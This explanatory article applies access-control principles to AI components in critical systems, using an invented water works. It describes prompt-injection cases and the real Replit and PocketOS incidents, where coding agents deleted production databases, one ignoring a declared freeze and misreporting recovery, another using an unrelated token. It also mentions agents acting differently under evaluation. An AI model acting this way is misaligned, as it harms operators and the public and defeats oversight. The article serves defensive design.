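# Access control for critical and sensitive systems that rely on AI components

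## Critical systems, AI components and the two directions of access

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information and computing services or to enter a physical facility. Banks, hospitals and power companies have long applied it to their staff and ordinary software. They now also have to apply it to software whose output comes from a machine-learning model, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software can be very useful and still be wrong, often when nobody predicted it. Organisations that cannot guarantee how the software will behave therefore need to know how far they can limit the harm by restricting what it may access.

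A critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or the environment, or interrupt an essential service. A sensitive system can cause serious harm without any physical failure, through the disclosure of data or the misuse of data, money or rights. An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its output comes from a machine-learning model. It may be a small predictive model or an AI agent, which chooses and carries out actions through software tools with little human input between steps. The deployer is the organisation that uses the component in its own operations, as distinct from the developer or supplier.

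| Term | Water | Health care | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Chlorine dosing at a treatment works | Infusion pumps on a ward | Ambulance dispatch |
| Sensitive system | Customers' billing records | Patient records | Benefit payments |
| AI component | Model that recommends a dose | Model that flags patients at risk of sepsis | Model that ranks benefit claims for checking |
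| Deployer | Water company | Hospital | Benefits office |

The EU's AI Act defines the deployer in nearly the same way. In its wording of May 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model can therefore be both provider and deployer. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers both critical and sensitive systems. It includes deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, which can happen even when every machine is working correctly.

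### An invented water works

A hypothetical water works treats river water for a mid-sized town and runs two AI components. The first, the dosing model, is a predictive model that reads the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the water and the chlorine level downstream. It recommends a chlorine dose every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The shift operator sees each recommendation on a control-room screen and either accepts it or enters another figure. Too little chlorine leaves microbes alive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink.

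The second is the maintenance agent, which is built on a large language model. It reads maintenance records, drafts work orders for repairs, and can email staff and outside contractors. It does not operate valves, but the records it reads describe the plant's equipment in detail. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, ranks asset inventories and network diagrams among the data most worth protecting from attackers. The guidance, published in December 2025, covers AI in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

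### Authentication, authorisation and audit

Suppose someone at a control-room terminal asks to raise the chlorine dose. A checkpoint, the mechanism that allows or refuses each requested action, first establishes who is asking. This is authentication, which NIST defines as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the requester need not be human. The checkpoint then determines whether this requester may perform this action on this resource, which is authorisation. If so, the command goes through. The checkpoint logs the decision either way, so that an auditor can later work out what happened and why.

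Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, called these three mechanisms the gold standard of security because each name begins with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. In the literature, the asker is called a principal, which is anyone or anything a system can identify and give permissions to.

Keeping the three apart matters because success at one is not evidence of success at another. The maintenance agent can prove its identity and still email the wrong file to the wrong contractor. If it had permission to send, the checkpoint worked correctly and the log will accurately record the email, but nothing prevented the mistake.

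### The access matrix

Authorisation needs a record of who may do what. The standard model is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971) set out in *Protection* for the time-sharing computers of the day. Each row is a principal, each column is a resource, and the entry A[p, r] is the set of operations that principal p may perform on resource r. A request by p to perform operation o on r succeeds exactly when o belongs to A[p, r], so an empty entry means no access. Part of the matrix for the invented water works might look like this.

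| | Sensor readings | Dose setting | Maintenance system | Email | Dosing model | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | read | read, write | read | send | view output | |
| Maintenance planner | | | read, draft, approve | send | | give tasks |
| Data engineer | read | | | send | retrain, replace | configure |
| Dosing model | read | recommend | | | | |
| Maintenance agent | | | read, draft | send | | |

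The dosing model may recommend a dose but not write one, and the agent may draft a work order but not approve it. Each of these entries is a permission. A principal's authority is the larger set of everything it can bring about with the permissions it holds or can borrow. For example, permission to read the maintenance system and permission to send email are each fairly harmless alone, but a principal with both can email the plant's records to anyone.

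Most entries in a real matrix are empty, so computers rarely store it whole. They store it by column, as an access control list attached to each resource, or by row, as a list of the capabilities each principal holds. Mistakes in the matrix tend to grant too much access. As Lampson observed in the later paper, people with too little access complain at once because they cannot work, whereas excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack.

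Filling in such a table by hand for five hundred employees is laborious, and two methods reduce the work. One is role-based access control (Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, 1995), in which administrators attach permissions to roles such as "shift operator" and then assign people to those roles. When an operator moves to the planning office, administrators change that person's role and leave the permissions of both roles as they were.

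Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies, decides each access request by checking attributes of the principal, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. Such a rule could let an operator change the dose only while on shift and from a terminal inside the control room.

### Two directions of access

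Both AI components appear in the matrix twice, as a column and as a row. The 1971 model allows this because its principals are also objects that others may access. A component's column shows who may question it, change its settings, retrain it or replace it. Its row shows what it may access, which for an agent can include records, software tools, networks and machines.

A deployer has to control both, and good control of one does not make up for neglect of the other. Even if the works guards the dosing model's column perfectly, so that only its own data engineer can retrain the model, the model can still recommend a bad dose. Only the limits in its row and the operator who reads the screen can then keep that dose out of the water. Conversely, an intruder who gets into the column can use everything the row allows.

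The original purpose of protection in computer systems was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users. Lampson argued in 1971 that every reason for limiting what users can do applies just as strongly to programs. Protection is needed because both users and programs can be malicious or make mistakes.

Permission to read gives a component access outwards, but it also gives anyone who can write what the component reads a way in. A contractor with no permissions on the maintenance agent can type a note on a service form. The form is added to the maintenance records, and the agent then reads the note. Lampson's list of the main forms of vulnerability includes this one, as bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", sometimes passed through several such programs in a row. Language models have made the problem much worse because they take both instructions and information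 as text.

### Where AI sits in an industrial control system

What a component can reach depends heavily on where it sits in the plant. Engineers commonly describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC list typical AI uses for each level, and the last column shows where the invented water works fits among them.

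| Level | Equipment | Typical AI use | Invented water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Controller of the dosing pump |
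| 2: Local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Control-room screens |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Dosing model |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of plant data; threat detection | Maintenance agent |

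Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. This keeps the least predictable components furthest from the pumps, but relying on that separation would be unwise. The agencies list potential uses alongside established ones, so the table does not show what plants actually run. They also note that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function, which can give a level 1 device a path to its vendor that bypasses the levels above. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency reported in October 2026 that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT.

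An AI component can also influence lower levels that it has no permission to access. The dosing model cannot access the pump at level 0 directly, but an operator who accepts all 96 of its recommendations a day in effect connects it to the pump.

### How AI components go wrong

The most obvious cause of unreliable behaviour is ordinary error, because a model sometimes generalises badly from its training data. Language models also hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. Developers typically train these models to produce text that people rate highly, which is a different skill from recognising what they don't know. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

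Drift occurs when operating conditions come to differ from those in the training data. Suppose the water works starts to draw on a second river that carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine. The dosing model was trained on data from the first river, so its recommendations are now too low, even though its software has not changed.

When real faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the dosing model also raises an alarm when readings look abnormal, and that it checks 35,040 intervals a year, 10 of which contain a real fault. If it catches 9 of those faults and wrongly flags 1% of the normal intervals, operators get about 350 false alarms and 9 true ones, so roughly one alarm in forty is real. This is why the agencies tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. Alarm errors also distract operators and can lead them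 to make errors of their own.

An outside attacker may corrupt a model's training data, craft an input that the model misclassifies, or use prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the water works, an attacker could place such text in the contractor's service note.

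The last cause is uninstructed action in pursuit of a goal. No attacker is involved, and the agent may understand its task quite well. In another example from ASD's ACSC, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. This follows the agent's literal instructions but defeats their purpose. The maintenance agent might similarly clear a backlog of repairs by emailing contractors to book work that no planner has approved.

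Government agencies have begun to plan for incidents involving such agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA have listed ten voluntary practices for such incidents. "Rogue" is a loose term, though, and ASD's ACSC applies it to agents that an attacker has compromised.

The causes are easier to separate in theory than during an incident. If the maintenance agent emails the plant's asset list to a stranger, it could have confused two addresses, followed a planted instruction or taken a shortcut towards some goal, and an investigator might need days to find out which. The remedies also differ, since retraining can correct drift but does little against prompt injection. A rule that the agent may write only to addresses on a fixed list would stop the email in all three cases without a diagnosis, which is the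 main attraction of limiting authority. The rule would not stop the agent from sending a wrong statement to a permitted address.

### Why testing cannot rule these out

Testing is an alternative, but it cannot fully establish that a component is trustworthy. It does find faults, and CISA and ASD's ACSC want it done away from the live plant before a component enters production. Testing works best on components like the dosing model, which calculates one number from a few measurements. Even then, tests cover only the conditions the tester thought of, and they cannot catch drift that happens later.

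Ordinary software already has this problem. Lampson pointed out that systems often have many happy users despite containing thousands of bugs, because normal use reaches very few of a system's possible states. An attacker looks for the states that normal use misses.

Agents are even harder to test. ASD's ACSC notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model or differences in context or surroundings, so passing a test once does not guarantee that the agent will pass it again. Suppose the maintenance agent does something harmful in 1 task out of 200, at random. Its chance of completing 300 test tasks without doing harm is 0.995^300, or about 22%. At 40 tasks a day, an agent that passed would then do harm about once every five days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without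 harm, all representative of real work.

Representative tests are lacking. According to ASD's ACSC, existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly match deployment conditions, and agents may behave differently while being evaluated. The agency gives no measurements for these claims, and how often agents behave differently under test probably varies greatly between models. The argument from sampling holds even if an agent behaves the same in both settings, because it would still meet situations in deployment that no test contained.

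ASD's ACSC therefore advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. At the hypothetical water works, drafting a work order for a planner to approve fits that description fairly well, but letting an agent that reads the plant's equipment records email anyone does not.

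## Least privilege as a limit on harm

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the current task. A maintenance agent that is allowed to email anyone has more than it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its classic form in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

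"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" offered least privilege as one of eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Another, fail-safe defaults, requires that a principal start with no access and gain it only through explicit permission. A mistake in such a system usually blocks legitimate access, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually allows access that should be denied and may go unnoticed for years.

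### From limited authority to limited harm

For an AI component, least privilege supports an argument that assumes nothing about how the component will behave. It has four premises:

1. Every consequential action by the AI component passes a checkpoint.
2. Each action that the checkpoint permits is tolerable on its own.
3. The permitted actions remain tolerable in combination.
4. The AI component cannot alter the checkpoint or its own permissions.

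If all four premises are true, the harm that the component can do stays within what the deployer can tolerate. Even the worst thing it could do would consist only of actions that the checkpoint permits, it could not make the checkpoint permit more, and the deployer has already judged every combination of those actions tolerable. The deployer can therefore work from a list of permissions instead of predicting the model's behaviour. The deployer decides what counts as tolerable. The water works, for example, might choose "no dose that could make anyone ill, and no loss of more than an hour's records". The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to a serious objection.

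Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and some of their actions may escape access checks because a rule about clicks cannot distinguish opening an invoice from paying it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn that checks on an agent's final tool calls can leave gaps of this sort. They also warn that if a checkpoint is itself a language model and refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. A deterministic checkpoint at the resource itself addresses both problems. Every request has to pass it, whether the request comes from a screen, a script or an agent.

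The same permission can cover both tolerable and harmful actions because it leaves out details that distinguish them. An AI component with permission to delete storage volumes could delete a harmless test copy, but deleting the live database would be ruinous. A component with permission to email an approved contractor could wrongly state that a valve is shut. The deployer can protect the live database by restricting the arguments of delete requests so that they cannot name its volume. No simple rule can check the statement about the valve, so the deployer needs either a person to approve the email or a physical device that makes the error harmless.

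Combinations of permissions are probably the hardest part of least privilege. Twelve permissions form 4,095 combinations (2^12 − 1), ignoring order and repetition. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recounts a report in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent had permission to do both. Repeating a single permitted action can do similar damage. Suppose the water works lets the dosing model change the chlorine dose by at most 0.05 milligrams per litre (mg/L) at a time, with no other limit. Each change is trivial, but 96 increases in a day add 4.8 mg/L. Agents can also compound their own mistakes by taking further actions based on a wrong decision, according to an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

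A system can limit the aggregate harm an agent can do by barring it from holding certain permissions in the same session and by capping the total effect of its actions over a period. Neither control is mature for AI agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that the two main gaps still open are limits on aggregation and enforcement while the agent is running.

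Finally, a component may be able to expand its own authority. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that to find out whether a user could ever access a file, an administrator has to check whether the user has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. For an agent, the administrator also has to check for passwords left in files, configuration scripts the agent can edit, and staff it can ask for more access. The deployer can respond by putting the permission records under a different principal's control and keeping credentials out of everything the component can read.

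### Thirty-five bad doses a year

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the dosing model's 35,040 recommendations a year is badly wrong, which gives about 35 bad ones, or one every ten days or so. The river water needs about 2 mg/L of chlorine, and any dose below 1 mg/L or above 4 mg/L is dangerous. Every bad recommendation falls outside that range, and the pump can deliver up to 10 mg/L. The model is equally unreliable in each row below, and only its permission differs.

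| The model may | Dangerous doses a year | Highest possible dose | The outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only advise | 3 or 4 if the operator misses one in ten; 35 if the operator accepts everything | 10 mg/L | The operator's attention |
| Write a dose between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L | None | 2.2 mg/L | Whether the band still suits the water |
| Write any dose | 35 | 10 mg/L | The model |

A model that can write doses within the narrow band is safer here than one that can only advise, because an operator can enter any dose an advisory model suggests. The band limits the size of every error, even if nobody is watching the screen. When the model tries to write 8 mg/L, the checkpoint rejects the value and the pump keeps its last permitted dose until the next recommendation 15 minutes later. The works could also combine operator review with the band by applying the band to whatever dose the operator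 accepts.

A faulty sensor could produce all 35 of the year's errors in a row, over 8 hours and 45 minutes. If the model could write any dose, it would send dangerous water into the town for that whole period. The band would instead keep the pump running at an old dose, which would be acceptable as long as the river did not change much in the meantime.

A tight limit can also prevent the correct dose. If the works switches to the second river, whose organic matter uses up chlorine, the right dose might rise to 3.5 mg/L. A band that stops at 2.2 mg/L would then make the pump underdose in all 96 intervals a day, even if the model's recommendations were perfect. A person, rather than the model, therefore has to be able to move the band, and a separate limit in the dosing hardware is useful in case that person moves it too far.

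### Five levels at which to cut an agent's privilege

The dosing model produces one number, which is easy to limit. An agent's authority has more parts, and a deployer can reduce it at five levels. Suppose the maintenance planner asks the agent to draft a work order for a leaking pump, P-12.

| Level | What the deployer limits | For the P-12 task |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The tools that the model's instructions describe | Search records and draft an order, but not email |
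| Tool invoked | The calls that the checkpoint accepts | Accept searches and drafts, refuse everything else |
| Arguments | The values that a call may contain | Only records and orders for P-12 |
| Data returned | The content that a permitted call sends back | Fault history, without door codes or contractors' phone numbers |
| Delegation | The authority that the agent may pass to another program | Reading P-12's history for ten minutes, with no right to pass it on |

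Limiting the tools an agent can see takes little effort, and it helps because agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Their own example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one project. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every project its user can access.

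Hiding a tool does not block the operation behind it, because an agent that can run commands and has a valid credential can contact the service directly. The checkpoint therefore also has to examine each call. Surapani and colleagues use the individual tool call as their basic unit of analysis because authentication alone does not show that a call belongs to the task a person delegated.

The system has to limit the data it returns before the model reads it. An administrator can withdraw permission to read door codes at any time, but if the codes are already in the model's context (the text it is working from), only discarding the context removes them. Delegation needs its own limit because an agent could otherwise start a second agent with wider permissions and have it do what the first may not. In a well-designed chain, each program passes on no more authority than it received.

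### How permissions accumulate

Even a careful set of permissions tends to grow. Administrators grant permissions to solve immediate problems, but removing them seldom helps anybody and may cause new problems. Excess access also draws no complaints, as Lampson observed of people, because an agent that has it still works well. For example, if an administrator lets the maintenance agent read the billing system in March to answer one question about a customer's meter, the agent will still have that permission in October unless somebody removes it. Staff roles accumulate in the same way when administrators add a new role and forget to remove the old one.

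Versatile agents also tend to have excess permissions, because a fixed set has to cover every task the agent might receive. For example, if an agent performs 12 kinds of task, and each needs 2 permissions common to all the tasks and 2 of its own, the full set has 26 permissions. Any single task uses 4 of them, or about 15%, which leaves 22 that the task doesn't need but an attacker could use.

Published figures suggest that excess permissions are normal. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor's analysis of several cloud services found that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. The vendor's figure should be treated with some caution because companies that sell access management benefit from alarming numbers. The GitHub figure shows how common excess permissions are, but not how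 many each workflow has.

The usual remedy is to give every permission an expiry date and renew it only if the logs show that the principal used it. This works well for routine tasks but badly for rare and important ones. For example, permission to close a flood valve may go unused for five years and then be essential.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent turns plain-language requests into working software. The agent deleted the application's live database, which by SaaStr's account held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent had direct access to this database because the same one was used for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised.

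Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The warnings were only text for the model to read, and nothing in the platform enforced them. The agent later told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said that this should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

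Replit applies least privilege by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but when a user publishes the application, the platform applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. An agent can therefore still cause a deletion in live data if the user publishes its work without reading the changes.

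The best-documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April. Crane, the company's founder, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the live system. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for an API token, a string that authenticates a program to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to delete the production volume in nine seconds.

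The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The volume's backups had apparently been deleted with it, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began to rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

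Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, of which this token had the broadest, covering the whole account, and he concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Three of the four kinds differ in where a token works (the whole account, one workspace or one project), and only the fourth, for outside applications, has finer permissions. Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, and it is not clear that any of the first three kinds would have been narrow enough.

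Railway's main remedy was to make deletions through its programming interface wait 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already did. The delay makes the error reversible but does not narrow the token's permissions. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which has a fixed set of tools, but overstates its protection by claiming that an agent therefore cannot go rogue. A fixed set of tools does not stop an agent from using other tokens it finds, and PocketOS's agent did its damage with a token from a file.

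The two deletions violated different premises of the argument. At SaaStr, the agent's ordinary permissions allowed an intolerable action. At PocketOS, the agent gained extra access through a credential that nobody had meant it to have, and it sent its request by a route that lacked the dashboard's delay. In both cases, the users relied on written instructions that the agent did not follow. These incidents show that such damage is possible with a leading model and that narrower permissions would have prevented it. They do not show how often agents with broad permissions cause damage, because nobody reports uneventful days.

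### Permissions that follow the task

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what a job requires. People use agents largely to avoid working that out in advance, which is a serious objection to fixed permissions. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a phone app has a settled purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's task depends on what its user asks for. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Clearing the agent's context first would be secure but would lose useful information, while keeping it means working out new permissions for an agent that may already have read an attacker's text.

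Narrow permissions produce frequent requests for approval, which broad permissions avoid by granting more access than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Some of these approvals were surely justified, since most requests in ordinary work are reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to examine each request closely.

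The proposed alternative, elastic least privilege, lets an agent's authority expand for a task and then shrink again. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a policy change, and the organisation's security staff set a ceiling of permission combinations that it may never hold. For permissions beyond the baseline but within the envelope, the agent applies to a separate program, the issuer, which grants them on short leases. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use and can give a permission back early.

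The cost depends partly on how powerful the extra permissions are. The suggested scale assigns 1 point to reading, 3 to writing and 9 to administering, and an agent's extension is the total for all permissions it holds above its baseline. If the maintenance agent leases permission to read a parts catalogue and to send email, which counts as writing, its extension is 1 + 3 = 4.

The cost also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main example of such a combination has three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a channel for changing things or communicating outside. If φ is the share of these properties that the session has already acquired, the cost multiplier is

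s = 1 / (1 − φ).

A session with none of the three properties has a multiplier of 1. One property raises it to 1.5, and two raise it to 3. The issuer refuses to grant the third, however much budget the agent has left. A session keeps its properties after a lease ends because the model retains what it read.

At the water works, the agent acquires two of the properties when it reads a contractor's note and the plant's equipment records. The issuer would then refuse it permission to send email, so an instruction planted in the note could not make it leak the records that way. But drafting a work order changes the maintenance system, which arguably counts as the third property. If the works counts it, the agent cannot do its main job in a single session. If the works decides that a draft is harmless because a planner will read it, the protection depends partly on the planner. Although the formula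 is precise, how much it protects depends on how the works classifies actions like this one.

Leases reduce how long a permission is available. If 4 of the agent's 40 daily tasks require email and each lease lasts 5 minutes, the agent can send email for 20 minutes a day, or 1.4% of the time. The risk probably falls by much less than the available time does, because a planted instruction takes effect while the agent is working, when a lease is likely to be open or the agent can request one.

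JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed charging for access in 2004. Its scheme for the intelligence community used tokens, each equal to the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's access to one document. Researchers who later designed such schemes for human users worried that constant budgeting would be a burden. An agent can compare token charges at every step without that burden, but it has no inherent incentive to save its budget, and the prospect of an audit does not deter it as it would an employee. The design therefore treats the agent as potentially hostile and relies on the issuer to enforce the limits.

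Parkinson and colleagues propose this approach but do not test it, and they describe its performance in practice as an open question. Their weights are administrative choices and do not measure the probability of harm. The proposal still partly answers the objection, because the owner has to foresee only the most authority that any task could justify, rather than every task. That is easier in a waterworks than in a software company, because routine maintenance is repetitive and a year of records would show most of what an agent needs. An emergency may require authority that nobody listed, and a deployer would do better to give it to an identifiable person than to the agent.

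## Restricting the people and suppliers who can use or change an AI component

The narrow band on the dosing model protects the town only as long as unauthorized people cannot widen it. The same is true of every limit on an AI component, because people set these limits and can remove them. In its draft controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) therefore applies least privilege to users as well as to models and their training pipelines.

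### Five kinds of human access

People can have five kinds of access to an AI component. These kinds differ mainly in how much of the component's later behaviour a single action can affect.

| Kind of access | Example at the water works | What one bad act can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Using outputs | Reading the recommended dose | One decision |
| Instructing the component | Asking the agent to draft a work order | One task |
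| Changing settings or prompts | Editing the agent's system prompt | Every task until somebody reverses the change |
| Replacing the model or its training data | Installing a retrained dosing model | Every output, in ways that only tests reveal |
| Administering permissions | Making somebody a data engineer | Anything, because the administrator can hand out the other four kinds |

A system prompt is the standing text that a language model receives before each user's request. An engineer who reads an edited prompt can see which words are new but may not be able to predict how they will affect the model's output. A retrained model is a file of numbers, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about the doses it will recommend by reading them.

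Training data needs as much protection as the model. A technician who can edit stored chlorine readings can change the dosing model at its next retraining, even with no permissions on the model itself.

Instructing a language model can also amount to changing its settings. If the maintenance agent keeps notes between tasks, a planner who tells it that from now on it should book contractors without asking has in effect edited its prompt. The works can prevent this by clearing the notes after each task.

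### Roles that one person must not combine

Under the works' original access matrix, the data engineer could retrain the dosing model and reconfigure the agent without anyone else's involvement. It would be safer to split these permissions between people.

| Role | Use outputs | Instruct | Change settings or prompts | Replace model or data | Administer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | Dosing model | | | | |
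| Maintenance planner | Agent | Agent | | | |
| Data engineer | Test copies | Test copies | Prepares | Prepares | |
| Process engineer | Dosing model | | Approves | Approves | |
| Access administrator | | | | | Grants and removes |
| Log reviewer | Logs only | | | | |
| Supplier's technician | | | | Delivers new versions | |

Nobody should both prepare a change and approve it, since the approval would then add nothing. The access administrator should do neither, because an administrator who could approve changes could also assign themselves the data engineer's role and push a change through alone. The log reviewer should not be the administrator or the data engineer, because their actions most need review. The data engineer should also stay off the shift rota, since otherwise the person judging the dosing model's recommendations may be the one who last changed the model.

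Besides its operators and planners, a small works needs only three people for this: a process engineer, a data engineer and an access administrator. A different person must hold each of these roles. The process engineer can also review the logs, but will then be checking some of their own approvals.

The software that assigns roles should block the forbidden combinations, and the logs should go somewhere the administrator cannot alter them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the OT network, with no control path back in. Separate roles also require separate accounts, which older equipment may not support. CISA accepts that operators in some plants share privileged accounts. Those plants can keep the shared password in a vault, a program that stores it, changes it regularly and can record who took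 it out.

### A supplier's update, step by step

Suppose that an outside supplier has a new version of the dosing model, and its technician has to deliver it from another city. CISA calls remote access a major weakness in OT, because it opens a way into old networks with little security of their own, but concedes that operators of distributed infrastructure may need it. The works could handle the update like this:

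1. The access administrator grants the technician rights that begin at 10:00 on Tuesday and end at 12:00.
2. The technician logs in to a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance for remote users. The login requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a physical device (multi-factor authentication).
3. The technician uploads the new model to a test area. The jump host records the session, and an employee watches it and can cut it off.
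4. The works' software checks the model's digital signature. At noon the technician's rights lapse, whether or not the work is finished.
5. The data engineer tests the model on a copy of the system.
6. The process engineer reads the results and approves or refuses the change.
7. The data engineer backs up the live system, installs the model and makes a second backup.

Multi-factor login makes a stolen password useless on its own. It does little against a dishonest technician or malware on a technician's laptop. CISA calls for it for all privileged remote access and for changes to the logic of critical systems. If the equipment is too old to support it, the jump host can require it instead.

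A permanent account would be usable for 8,760 hours a year, whereas one limited to four two-hour windows would be usable for 8, less than 0.1% of the time. As with an agent's leases, the risk falls by a smaller proportion than the hours, because an intruder who already controls the technician's laptop can wait for the next window.

To sign a model, the supplier's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key that only the supplier holds. The works recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one number in the file since the supplier signed it. A valid signature does not show that the model is good or that its training data was clean. An intruder who can reach the private key could also sign an altered model, so the key should not be kept on a computer that installs updates.

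An AI component's output depends on more than the model file. NIST includes software libraries, data pipelines and configuration files in the approved baseline, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Even small changes therefore need testing. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest starting with simple test set-ups that can be run again quickly, then moving on to realistic ones that include actual hardware.

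For the dosing model, the data engineer can replay last year's 35,040 intervals through the old and new versions. If their outputs differ by more than 0.2 mg/L in 700 intervals (2%), the process engineer can study those 700 instead of the whole year. A new prompt for the maintenance agent is harder to compare with the old one, because each test task needs several runs and the tests will still miss rare failures.

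### AI features inside purchased equipment

A jump host controls only the connections that pass through it. Suppose the works buys a pump controller with a built-in model that adjusts the pump's speed and downloads updates from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then replace the model without logging in to anything the works owns.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to address suppliers' use of AI in the purchase contract. The supplier should disclose which features use AI, where the models run and how it will use the plant's data, and should warn the owner if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. Owners should also ask whether the equipment can run without a continuous connection to the supplier. The contract should specify when AI features can be on or off and give the operator control over that setting.

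The right to switch a feature off is of little use if the pump cannot run safely without it. The works should test the pump with the feature off before accepting delivery, and check after every update that the feature is still off. A small water company may struggle to get such terms from a large manufacturer, but it has more bargaining power before it has paid.

### Triton and the position of a key

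In 2017 intruders used malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan to reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut the plant down if the process becomes dangerous. The attack did not involve AI, but outsiders changed a program that the plant depended on, and organizations that deploy AI models face the same threat to those models.

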